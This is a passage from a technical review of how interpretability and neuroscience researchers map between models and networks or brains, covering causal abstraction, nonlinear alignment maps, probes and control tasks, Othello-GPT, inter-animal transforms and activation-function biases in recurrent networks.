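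The map does two things in the proof. First, it encodes the entire input in each of its coordinates, so any variable of the algorithm can be computed from any coordinate. This is possible because the inputs are countable, while a single real number can take uncountably many values. Second, it converts mixtures of codes back into activations. Swapping a coordinate between two runs creates a mixture that no ordinary input produces, so the mixture can be mapped to any activations not already in use, including ones that make the network output the algorithm's answer. The proof chooses those activations, so in effect the map computes the answer, which the rest of the network only outputs.

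The theorem does not apply to the three-unit addition network because the network fails the second condition. The rival algorithm needs b to compute T, but the inputs (2, 3, 4) and (3, 2, 4) produce the same activations, so no map can recover b from the activations.

Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, since a theorem that maps exist does not show that anyone could find them in practice. Their nonlinear maps were reversible neural networks. On the matching task, with a small network of three hidden layers, linear maps fitted the expected algorithm much worse in the third layer than in the first. With a nonlinear map, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so the linear result does not by itself establish where the network stores its variables. The most complex map also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

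The results for language models are starker. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models, and texts such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Of the four model sizes they tested, only the two larger ones learned the task. But nonlinear maps reached perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. These models don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

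Only one algorithm, which copies the first item of the matching task and does everything else in one step, scored near 50% with every map. This seems to reflect the map's limited capacity rather than a strength of the test. The map fitted 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but could not fit 1,280,000.

### Several explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many conflicting explanations using only groups of ordinary units, even without flexible maps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation.

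The researchers looked for a mechanism in both of the usual ways. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret its units. Many different circuits computed XOR without error, and a single circuit allowed several consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for units that match its variables. Both algorithms they tested achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), each in several different places in the network.

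Several different explanations can easily fit XOR. It has only four possible inputs, so each intervention has 16 pairs of base and source. It also has several natural algorithms. One checks that at least one of its two bits is true and that they are not both true, while another checks for each of the two mixed cases separately. A richer task would rule out more candidates, but the result shows that a perfect score does not establish that an explanation is the only one, even when the alignment map is the identity.

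Méloux and colleagues say two explanations conflict only if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but disagree about the algorithm or its location. Descriptions at different levels of detail do not conflict in this sense. The addition algorithm and the equations for h₁, h₂ and h₃ are both correct, but the algorithm leaves out some of what the equations contain.

### Restricting the map

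The obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, which cannot carry out the elaborate coding in the proof. They tested this on networks whose algorithm they knew. Two algorithms compute the same function of three conditions P, Q and R:

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

Q and (P or R)

The researchers trained some networks to hold the first algorithm's intermediate results in their second layer, and others to hold the second algorithm's. Linear maps gave perfect IIA for the algorithm the network used and about 0.75 or 0.65 for the other, so they identified the right algorithm in both cases. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared. These networks were well suited to linear maps because training had placed each intermediate result in its own group of units.

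A linear map can miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence by using a vector's direction for each symbol and its length for the symbol's position. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, but did not rule one out.

Linear maps can also find variables that are not there. Suppose we add a fourth unit, h₄ = ReLU(b), to the addition network, with no connection to the output, so the network's output stays the same. Now let the map replace h₃ with t = h₃ + h₄, which equals b + c, and leave the other units alone. If we paste the source's t, which is 8, into the base run, where h₄ is 3, then undoing the map sets h₃ to 5. The output becomes 5 − 0 + 5 = 10, as the rival algorithm predicted. The rival now passes for every pair of inputs, although the network never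 adds b to c before adding a. Checking for unnatural activations would not help, since the pasted values (5, 0, 5, 3) are what the network produces on the ordinary input (2, 3, 5).

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this happens in language models. What they call a parasite feature joins a direction that separates inputs by some property to another direction that changes the output, even though the model does not use the first to control the second. They prove that a linear map can always make this connection if the inputs form clusters along the first direction that are far apart relative to the spread within each cluster. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, covers rotations.

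Their first example is deliberately absurd. In English, a subject's gender doesn't affect whether its verb is singular or plural, but the researchers trained a map on Pythia-1b that made gender control the verb. Giving "the man" the gender value from "the woman" then pushed the model from "is" towards "are". The map, which was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, rotated the activations and then applied a linear function to two of the coordinates.

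A researcher could easily believe the second example. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and an established benchmark includes the hypothesis that language models may do the same. The researchers could not find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8b using rotations, but they could using the slightly more flexible map. Replacing "carry" with "no carry" changed the answer from 91 to 81, as it should. The researchers then removed the two dimensions they had found with the map. The model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly relied on them. This is strong evidence but not proof, because language models can sometimes make up for a missing part. The model might also keep a real carry variable elsewhere, in a nonlinear form.

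### New inputs and the network's own variables

Another reply is to check whether the alignment holds on new inputs. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map no longer worked on the randomly initialised model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. The map seems to have depended on particular names in the random model and on something more general in the trained one.

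As with encoding models, a match supports a claim only about the kind of inputs tested. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about concepts that repeat in a cycle, includes this limit in its definition of causal abstraction. The definition requires the algorithm to match the network on every pair in a stated set of input pairs.

Geiger and colleagues base their answer to the theorem on generalisation. They accept that a network may implement almost any algorithm under some map, because the map gives a researcher the promised control over the output. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network. People usually want an explanation that predicts what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. For this, they argue, the variables have to be native to the way the system works. They cite evidence that linear alignments can help predict whether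 a model will succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

They also give an example of a variable that is not native. A circuit for the matching task uses the inputs to compute whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is. It never separately computes whether the second pair matches. But that follows from the first result and the final answer, so a reversible relabelling can supply the missing step and turn this circuit into the three-gate algorithm.

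Testing on new inputs is a weaker safeguard than this discussion suggests. Once the network has its spare unit, the rival algorithm for addition passes on every possible input. Deleting h₄ exposes it, because the deletion leaves the network's sums unchanged but destroys the alignment. A test for native variables therefore has to include damage to the network as well as swaps.

Méloux and colleagues suggest judging explanations by whether they help to predict or control a network, in which case several can be acceptable. This standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to steer the output, and both addition algorithms would meet it. But they can't both be true accounts of the intermediate steps, because only one of them requires h₄.

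The case for free form therefore holds, with limits on the map. Researchers need to choose the class of maps before they search, check that no map in the class works on a network with random weights, and test on inputs that share no names or other particulars with the training data. Removing the directions that the map finds should also impair the behaviour, unless the network has a backup mechanism. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) instead starts with a correct abstraction and examines which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve it. In the addition network, replacing h₁ and h₂ with their sum and difference is one such change, because swapping the new pair still swaps S and nothing else.

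Within these limits, an explainer can describe S correctly without containing a ReLU, but it doesn't show how the network computes S. Explaining why h₁ is zero when a + b is negative still requires a description with the right nonlinearity.

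## The mapping function between explainer and target

If researchers let an alignment map take any form, almost any algorithm can pass as a description of a network that solves the task. How well an explainer appears to fit therefore depends partly on which maps they allow. Encoding models raise the same problem because they also rely on a fitted map. Neuroscientists usually require that map to be linear, but some doubt that this is the right limit. One recent proposal is to set the limit experimentally, by measuring how flexible the maps between animals' brains have to be.

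*Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) explains why researchers can rarely do without a map. A theory may predict that a neuron fires more when an animal sees a face, but not how much more. Anatomy doesn't reveal which neurons in a particular brain will respond to faces. The measurements are also noisy and often indirect. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), for example, picks up changes in the blood that follow neural activity rather than the activity itself.

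### Linear maps and what neurons can read

Most encoding studies fit the map by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Linear maps need little data and computing power, and many neuroscientists also defend them on theoretical grounds. In the standard picture, a neuron adds up weighted inputs. So if a linear decoder can extract some information from a brain region, a neuron that receives input from enough of that region could too. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that some researchers call such information "explicit".

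Suppose two neurons each respond at a level of 1 or −1 relative to their average. A downstream neuron can use the first neuron's level directly, but whether the two levels agree depends on their product. The two levels determine this product, but no weighted sum of them equals it, so computing it requires a nonlinear operation.

The retina is a realistic case. It responds differently to a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog, but its responses to the two categories are so entangled that no linear decoder could separate cats from dogs in general. A decoder with one weight per neuron can still learn the right answer for each photograph in a fixed set, so Kriegeskorte and Douglas's requirement to test decoders on new images applies here too.

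Ivanova and colleagues doubt that linear decoders are a good model of how neurons extract information from other neurons. Neurons probably combine their inputs nonlinearly, so a linear decoder can be too strict. It can also be too permissive, because it can use signals that neurons cannot. A neuron probably takes input from only a few of the neurons in a region, and no region could receive all the signals in a whole-brain recording. In fMRI scans of V1, a linear decoder can identify the orientation of a line partly from large-scale biases across voxels, which are distinct from the activity of the orientation-selective cells.

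Linear weights also do not always show which measurements carry the information. Suppose voxel 1 contains a stimulus signal plus noise, s + n, and voxel 2 contains only the same noise, n. The best decoder subtracts voxel 2 from voxel 1, so voxel 2 gets a large weight even though it contains no information about the stimulus.

### Fitting the map to the research goal

Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the choice of map should depend on what the researcher wants to know. If the question is only whether a region carries some kind of information, any map will do, provided its predictions hold on new data. The same is true if the researcher wants to simulate a brain region accurately in order to try out experiments on a computer.

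Comparing models calls for a more restricted mapping function. Suppose we want to know whether an early or a late layer of a network better predicts a visual area. A powerful nonlinear map could turn the early layer's features into the late layer's, which would erase the difference we were looking for.

Sometimes a particular nonlinear map is better than a linear one. The blood response in fMRI is a nonlinear transformation of neural activity, and physiologists know something about its shape. If the map omits this transformation, a model whose features happen to resemble the blood response may predict the fMRI data better than a model that describes the neurons more accurately.

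They therefore suggest replacing the division into linear and nonlinear maps with a measure of complexity. This could be the number of parameters in the map, the length of its shortest description, or the number of training examples needed to fit it. These measures don't always agree. A linear map that uses three features out of 500 has as many parameters as one that uses them all, but a much shorter description.

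This is sound advice for someone with a clear goal, but it doesn't settle how much complexity to allow when the goal is to test whether a model works like the brain. A complexity measure ranks the maps but provides no basis for choosing a cutoff.

### Matching single units

A much stricter policy is to pair units and not mix them. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a version that works for networks of different sizes. Each unit in a network of N units holds a share of 1/N, and the method distributes the shares of one network's units among the units of the other. If P_ij is the amount that passes between units i and j, and C_ij is the correlation between their responses, the score is

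s = max over P of Σ P_ij C_ij

where every unit must give or receive exactly its share. For two networks of equal size, this is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

The fixed shares prevent a large network from matching everything. Suppose networks X and Y have three units each, with no correlation between them, and network Z has six units that copy all of X and all of Y. If each unit were matched to its best partner, X and Y would both match Z perfectly, even though X and Y have nothing in common. Under soft matching, only half of X's shares can go to its copies in Z, so the score between X and Z is 0.5.

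Khosla and Williams used the method to test whether the individual units of trained networks are arbitrary. They compared the same layer in two image-recognition networks while gradually rotating the activation space of one. A linear map can undo any rotation, so a linear score could not detect the change. The soft matching score fell as the rotation grew, even when the two networks had different architectures or different training data. Their likely explanation is that the ReLU activation function acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' own axes special, whereas a purely linear network could use any axes equally well.

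They also compared four networks with people's fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs. Linear maps gave similar rankings regardless of architecture or visual pathway. Soft matching ranked convolutional networks above transformers as models of the ventral visual pathway. It also showed that networks trained to recognise objects fit this pathway better than they fit two other pathways. The result suggests that linear maps miss real differences, but a strict map might also detect differences that don't matter, such as those between two healthy brains.

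### The inter-animal transform class

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2025) addresses this by first comparing brains with each other. Cao and Yamins, who are coauthors, had already allowed for differences between animals in their standard for explanatory models. Even among humans, the estimated number of neurons in the neocortex varies by up to a factor of two.

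The inter-animal transform class (IATC) is the strictest set of functions that still maps neural responses between subjects in a population as accurately as possible. A set is stricter than any larger set that contains it, so one-to-one pairings are stricter than linear maps. A model passes if functions in the IATC can translate its activity into an animal's, and the animal's into the model's, about as well as they translate between two animals.

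Thobani and colleagues first looked for the class in a simulated population, where they could record every unit. They took a network developed as a model of mouse visual cortex and replaced its ReLUs with a smooth function, softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), followed by noise like that of real neurons. They trained several copies, one for each simulated animal, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images.

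Ridge regression between the same layers of two copies gave only moderate accuracy, especially in the middle layers. But the weighted sums that enter the activation functions were close to linearly related in every layer, so the moderate accuracy does not imply that the copies had learned different things. The activation function made the two copies diverge, and they converged again at the next layer's weighted sums, a pattern the researchers call a "zippering" effect.

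An activation function can hide a linear relation between two units. Suppose the weighted sum in the second copy is always the negative of the sum in the first. For sums of −3, 0 and 3 in the first unit, its outputs are about 0.05, 0.69 and 3.05, and the second unit's are 3.05, 0.69 and 0.05. A straight line through the two outer points predicts that the second unit's output at the middle point is 2.4, but the correct value is 0.69.

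Their zippering transform removes this error in three steps:

1. It inverts the activation function of the source network, using ln(eʸ − 1) to recover each weighted sum from the output y.
2. It applies a fitted linear map from the source's weighted sums to the target's.
3. It applies the activation function again to predict the target's outputs.

In the example, the first step turns 0.69 back into 0, the second multiplies that by −1, and the third gives 0.69. The method needs an invertible activation function. A ReLU would not work because it returns 0 for every negative sum.

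The transform predicted the responses of other copies much better than ridge regression did. A seven-layer network fitted to a million response patterns did not do substantially better, so the transform's accuracy was probably close to the best possible. An approximate version is for cases where the exact activation function is unknown. It rescales the source responses to make them more normally distributed and uses an exponential in the third step. This version also beat ridge regression, though by less.

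### Accuracy and specificity

A good map should also fail when it ought to, for example between different layers. Thobani and colleagues measure this with a silhouette score. For the responses of one layer in one copy, let a be the average dissimilarity to the same layer in other copies, and b the average dissimilarity to all other layers. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means that a layer resembles its counterparts much more than anything else. If a moderately flexible map gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the score is 0.75. A very strict map cannot match even equivalent layers, so it might raise a to 0.7 while raising b only to 0.9, and the score would fall to 0.22. A very flexible map might keep a at 0.2 but reduce b to 0.4, for a score of 0.5.

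In the simulated networks, the zippering transform generally had higher specificity than ridge regression or soft matching. Soft matching did worse because it found little similarity between equivalent layers, and the seven-layer network did worse because it made different layers look alike. These results are the basis for the paper's main claim that researchers can distinguish one system from another without giving up predictive accuracy.

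The claim is convincing within its scope, but the test measures only whether a map can distinguish layers or brain areas. A map could do that perfectly and still give the same score to two models with different mechanisms. Whether regression scores can identify an architecture is a separate, harder question.

The transform can also hide a difference in functional form. If a researcher inverts one activation function in the first step and applies a different one in the third, two networks with different activation functions can match perfectly, provided their weighted sums are linearly related. To penalize a model for a wrong nonlinearity, the researcher has to fix both functions in advance, using maps between animals. The approximate version of the transform is more lenient because it fits the rescaling in the first step to the source's responses.

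### Mice and people

The mouse data came from electrodes in six brain areas of 31 mice, which viewed 118 visual stimuli with 50 trials per stimulus. The task was to predict one mouse's responses from those of the others. Soft matching did worst, ridge regression did substantially better, and the approximate zippering transform did best. Ridge regression and the transform also distinguished brain areas better than soft matching did.

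This is the most direct evidence in the study that a map between brains should include a nonlinearity. Thobani and colleagues say only that it hints at the pattern they found in the simulated networks, in which the inputs to the neurons are linearly related. Confirming the pattern would require measuring those inputs, which is much harder than recording when neurons fire.

The human data were fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs in seven visual areas, and ridge regression predicted them best. The zippering transform came close but had no noticeable advantage, perhaps because a voxel pools so many neurons that the effect of each one's activation function disappears. Soft matching again did poorly, and regressions that forced most weights to zero did worse than ridge regression. The researchers didn't have enough data to test a flexible nonlinear map. A linear map may therefore be the best choice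 for fMRI without being evidence about the functional form of the underlying neurons.

They acknowledge several limitations. Random starting weights and training order may produce variation quite unlike that between real brains. They tried a few existing kinds of map, whereas the definition requires searching all of them, and the small mouse dataset kept absolute accuracy low. They also don't correct for noise in the responses they predict from. They accept Khosla and Williams's evidence that individual axes matter, and expect a better map to combine the zippering transform with limits on how freely it can mix units.

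### Predicting in both directions

When two animals are compared, either can be the source or the target of the map, so the IATC requires maps in both directions between model and brain. Most encoding studies test only the map from model to brain. If a brain region represents two features and a model represents those two plus a third, the model can predict the region perfectly. Only the map from brain to model reveals the third feature, because nothing in the region predicts it.

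The surplus seems to be large. *Reverse Predictivity*, a study from Kohitij Kar's laboratory at York University, compared vision networks with neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the ventral pathway. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the stimuli were 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and another 300 images of the same objects in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. Models that explained about half the variance in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Maps between the neurons of two monkeys showed no such asymmetry. The parts of the models that matched the brain also predicted human behaviour better.

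Mapping from brain to model can separate models that score alike when mapped from model to brain. Thobani and colleagues tested topographic networks, whose training also constrains how their units are arranged in space. Ridge regression from model to brain hardly distinguished them from ordinary networks. Regression from brain to model clearly favoured topographic networks with a moderate spatial constraint, which agrees with earlier evidence from one-to-one matching. Brain-to-model regression also separated Khosla and Williams's four networks more strongly than soft matching had. Part of the evidence for strict maps therefore came from testing regression in only one direction. In the mouse data, however, the methods separated models about equally well when the two directions were averaged.

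A model can raise its reverse score, the share of variance in its units that neurons explain, by concentrating its activity in fewer dimensions. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) describes an image network trained with a penalty that had this effect. Its reverse score with macaque neurons rose from 12% to 29%, and the harmonic mean of the scores in both directions rose from about 20% to 31%. These figures imply that the network's prediction of the neurons fell from roughly 60% to roughly 33%, a bigger loss than the "modest" one the paper describes. Being easier to predict doesn't by itself make the network's computations more like the brain's.

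### Probes and control tasks

Language model researchers use maps in much the same way when they train probes. A probe is a classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the activation vector and g turns the scores into a prediction. An MLP probe puts one or more hidden layers in place of W. As Barez and colleagues point out, neither kind shows that the model uses the property, since activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads.

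A flexible probe might also learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same in every sentence, and trained the probe to predict these labels. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

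"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes that predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on this task and 71.2% on a control task, in which each distinct word was assigned a random label that the probe had to memorise. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the extra layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6% and left the real score almost unchanged at 97.2%, which shows that a nonlinear probe need not memorise as much as the 1,000-unit one did.

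Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, however. The same probes were more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first, possibly because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation can't help a probe predict random labels. Its method, which probes a model by prompting it, scored 74.48% on a control task and so looked unselective, although other tests suggested the reverse.

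### The Othello network

The best-known dispute over linear and nonlinear probes concerns a network that plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs, and flip any lines of the opponent's discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. It learned to predict legal next moves without seeing a board.

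They then trained probes to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Changing the activations changed the network's moves as expected. These results suggested that Othello-GPT had a model of the board and stored it nonlinearly.

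Later work supported only the first half of that conclusion. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes worked extremely well. In a replication, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), probe accuracy rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. When Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

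The relabelling works because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rules are the same for each. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when the product mt is 1. No weighted sum of m and t gives this product, but two ReLU units do:

mt = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

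If the network stores m and t linearly, a probe with a hidden layer can compute the colour from them. The first probes showed that the colour was recoverable, but the probes, rather than the network, could have performed the nonlinear step. Choosing the wrong variables affected the linear probe the same way a nonlinear code would have.

### Baselines and simpler probes

A recent reanalysis makes the difference between the two labellings even clearer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, the accuracy one can reach from simple facts about the input, and a ceiling, the accuracy one could reach from the whole input. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

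(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the floor uses only who placed each disc, ignoring any later flips, and is 80% accurate when squares are labelled black, white or empty. The linear probe is 74% accurate, which is below the floor, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks flips. When discs are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, the floor is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, closing more than nine-tenths of the gap to perfect accuracy.

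Garg found that other well-known probes look weaker by this standard. Researchers had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies between 94% and 98%. A classifier given only short word sequences from the conversations reached between 92% and 98%. These attributes were easy to guess because the conversations had been written to reveal them. By contrast, probes for whether a statement is true reached 97% when trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, while the text-only classifier was at chance.

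Some linear probes are much simpler than others. The standard Othello probe has 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) builds each direction by combining a vector for the square with a vector for its state. The resulting probe still reaches 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters compared to the standard probe's 98,304. It therefore supports the more specific claim that the network represents "mine" in a related way on different squares. This is a good argument for Ivanova and colleagues' proposal to measure a mapping's complexity instead of only asking whether it is linear.

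Simple nonlinear probes can also be useful. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes one that recovers the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) offer a principle for choosing such probes. They prove that, under mild conditions, if two models give the same output scores through a linear final step, their last hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. Anything a probe finds in one model should therefore remain findable after such a change of coordinates.

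The only families of probes that meet this requirement and stay simple are polynomials up to some degree. A family is simple here if every probe in it is a weighted sum of the same finite set of functions. Linear probes have degree 1, and degree 2 adds products such as mt. On a task about agreement between tokens, a restricted kind of degree-2 probe scored 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than linear probes on a standard measure of classifier performance, across several sizes of the Pythia models.

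This proof depends heavily on its definition of "simple". A ReLU probe with a fixed number of hidden units also keeps its form under any change of coordinates, but the sum of two such probes may need more units, so the family doesn't meet the definition. The symmetry holds only where a model reads its activations linearly, which excludes the inputs to an activation function.

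## The nonlinearity of single units

The symmetry in Lee and Kondor's proof does not hold at activation functions, whose shape affects which computations a network can easily implement. An explanatory model whose units apply a different function may therefore compute the same outputs in a different way.

Neuroscientists run this risk when they train a recurrent network on an animal's task and treat the result as a hypothesis about the animal's brain. Different models use ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units. Researchers commonly assume that the choice doesn't matter, since a recurrent network with enough units can approximate any dynamical system. Tolmachev and Engel (2025) test this assumption in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*.

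### Six architectures and three tasks

Their networks have 100 units, whose activity y follows

τ dy/dt = −y + f(W_rec y + W_in u)

Here u is the input, W_rec holds the connections among the units, τ sets how quickly activity changes, and f is the activation function. They compared ReLU with two S-shaped functions, the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1, and tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. They trained networks with each function both with and without Dale's law, a rule that makes every unit either excitatory or inhibitory, as in the cortex, which gave six architectures. For each task, they trained 100 networks per architecture to a similar level of performance and analysed the best 50. The other 50 gave similar results.

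The main task is a context-dependent decision. On each trial, the network receives evidence about motion and about colour, each of which can point left or right, and a context cue indicates which of the two to use. For evidence of strength c between −1 and 1, one input channel carries (1 + c)/2 and the other (1 − c)/2, so inputs during training stay between 0 and 1. In the second task, the network must respond to a number only if it is above 0.5. In the third, it must remember a number and reproduce it after a cue.

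Tanh networks differed most from the others. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, activity stayed near zero while only the context cue was on and spread out when the stimulus arrived. In tanh networks, the cue alone spread activity far apart. Imposing Dale's law changed the ReLU and sigmoid networks somewhat but had little effect on tanh networks. A tanh unit can have negative activity, which reverses the effect of all its outgoing connections, so fixing the signs of those connections doesn't make the unit excitatory or inhibitory.

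Some of these differences did not come from learning, because the patterns of activity already differed between untrained networks. The fixed points, states in which activity stops changing under constant input, are stronger evidence because they were largely indistinguishable across activation functions before training but not after. The three activation functions also gave distinct results in the other two tasks.

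### Inhibition and saturation

To find out how the networks made context-dependent decisions, Tolmachev and Engel fitted an eight-node circuit to each of the ten best networks of every architecture. On average, these circuits accounted for 71% to 92% of the variance in activity, depending on the architecture, and at least 95% of the variance in the output.

The circuits ignored an irrelevant stimulus in two ways. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the context node inhibits the nodes that represent the irrelevant feature, so they stay silent and cannot affect the choice. In tanh networks, the context node instead pushes the irrelevant nodes to the top of the tanh curve and the relevant nodes to the bottom, where the curve is also flat. Before the stimulus arrives, the two groups cancel each other at the output. A relevant stimulus lifts its nodes onto the steep part of the curve, which changes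 the output, while an irrelevant one pushes its nodes further along the flat top.

A simplified version with one node for each feature shows the difference. Let a stimulus of strength s add 3s to its node's input. In the ReLU version, the context cue subtracts 3 from the irrelevant node:

relevant: ReLU(3s), irrelevant: ReLU(3s − 3)

For any s up to 1, the irrelevant node stays at 0. In the tanh version, the cue adds 3 to the irrelevant node and subtracts 3 from the relevant one:

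relevant: tanh(3s − 3), irrelevant: tanh(3s + 3)

With no stimulus, the nodes are at −0.995 and 0.995 and their sum is 0. A relevant stimulus with s = 1 raises the sum to 0.995, whereas an irrelevant one raises it by less than 0.005.

Both versions ignore irrelevant stimuli within the training range, but they make opposite predictions outside it. If the irrelevant stimulus has strength 2, the ReLU node's activity rises to 3, the same level that the strongest relevant stimulus produced in its own node during training. The tanh node's activity still hardly changes. Tolmachev and Engel confirmed both predictions in the full networks. Strong irrelevant stimuli biased the choices of ReLU and sigmoid networks but did not affect those of tanh networks.

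The shapes of the curves suggest why training led to different circuits. ReLU and sigmoid units can be silent and insensitive to their input at the same time. A tanh unit is most sensitive when its activity is zero, so it becomes insensitive only when it is strongly active. Sigmoid units are also insensitive near their maximum activity, so sigmoid networks could have used saturation too, but training penalised high activity, which may have favoured silence.

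People also make more errors when a strong irrelevant stimulus conflicts with the relevant one, as in the Stroop task, where they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Tolmachev and Engel take this as a reason to prefer ReLU and sigmoid networks as models of the brain, even though the tanh circuit is more robust. This is weak evidence, because many mechanisms would let strong distractors affect choices. A better reason is that neurons cannot have negative firing rates. But their main result doesn't depend on which function is closest to the brain's. A researcher who picked the wrong function could match an animal's choices on every stimulus in the experiment and still be wrong about how the animal ignores distractors.

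### Fitting a circuit with the wrong activation function

Tolmachev and Engel gave each eight-node circuit the same activation function as the network it was meant to explain. Their experiment therefore shows that networks with different activation functions learn different circuits, but not what one would find in a given network by fitting an explanatory model with the wrong activation function.

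Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, introduced this kind of explainer and ran one test of a mismatch. Their latent circuit model describes the activity y of many neurons through the activity x of a few nodes:

y = Qx

dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)

z = w_out x

The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and z is the output for the task. Fitting uses only the target's activity and outputs, but the result also implies something about the target's connections. If we put y = Qx into the target's own equation and multiply by Qᵀ, the two descriptions agree only if

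Qᵀ f(W_rec Qx + W_in u) = f(w_rec x + w_in u)

If f is a ReLU on both sides of the equation and every unit is above its threshold, f acts as the identity. If the equation also holds for enough different states and inputs, the connections must satisfy Qᵀ W_rec Q = w_rec, so the small circuit is a pattern within the large network's wiring. This step relies on both systems having the same nonlinearity.

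In a trained ReLU network of 50 units, the latent circuit explained 96% of the variance in activity. Its connections correlated at 0.89 with those computed from the network's wiring. Langdon and Engel then weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes, which made the latent circuit respond to irrelevant colours. The corresponding change to the full network had a similar effect on its choices.

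To test the effect of a mismatched nonlinearity, they trained networks with the softplus function (k/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)) and fitted them with ReLU circuits. They tried a range of values for β and let the gain k vary between units. The mismatch did not significantly affect the quality of the fit or the match between the connections.

This is reassuring but covers only a mild mismatch. With k = 1, softplus exceeds a ReLU by at most 0.69/β, at x = 0. Both functions are close to zero for strongly negative inputs and grow without limit for positive ones. The test shows that rounding off the ReLU's corner does little harm, but it didn't include a function with a ceiling, and the tanh circuit depends on having one.

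*CORNN* (2023), which presents a fast method for fitting recurrent networks to neural activity, includes a larger mismatch. In one test, the fitted network followed different equations from the network that generated the data, yet it still reproduced the observed units' activity on a trial with a new perturbation. The paper treats the fitted connections as functional, meaning they account for the activity but don't correspond to synapses. A mismatched explainer can therefore pass some intervention tests without having the target's wiring.

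The form of the explanatory model also affects what we conclude about real brains. Langdon and Engel fitted ReLU circuits to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys making context-dependent decisions, and found that context inhibited irrelevant features. Earlier analyses of the same recordings had found little suppression. When Langdon and Engel removed the connections among the latent nodes, they too found less suppression.

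It could have done so through the activation function as well. A single ReLU node is insensitive only below its threshold, so a small ReLU circuit has no simple way to express the saturation mechanism. To check that the recordings constrained their circuits, Langdon and Engel shuffled the neural responses across trial conditions, refitted the model, and found that the connections varied more than they had with the real data. But this control also used ReLU nodes, so it couldn't reveal a bias that came from them.

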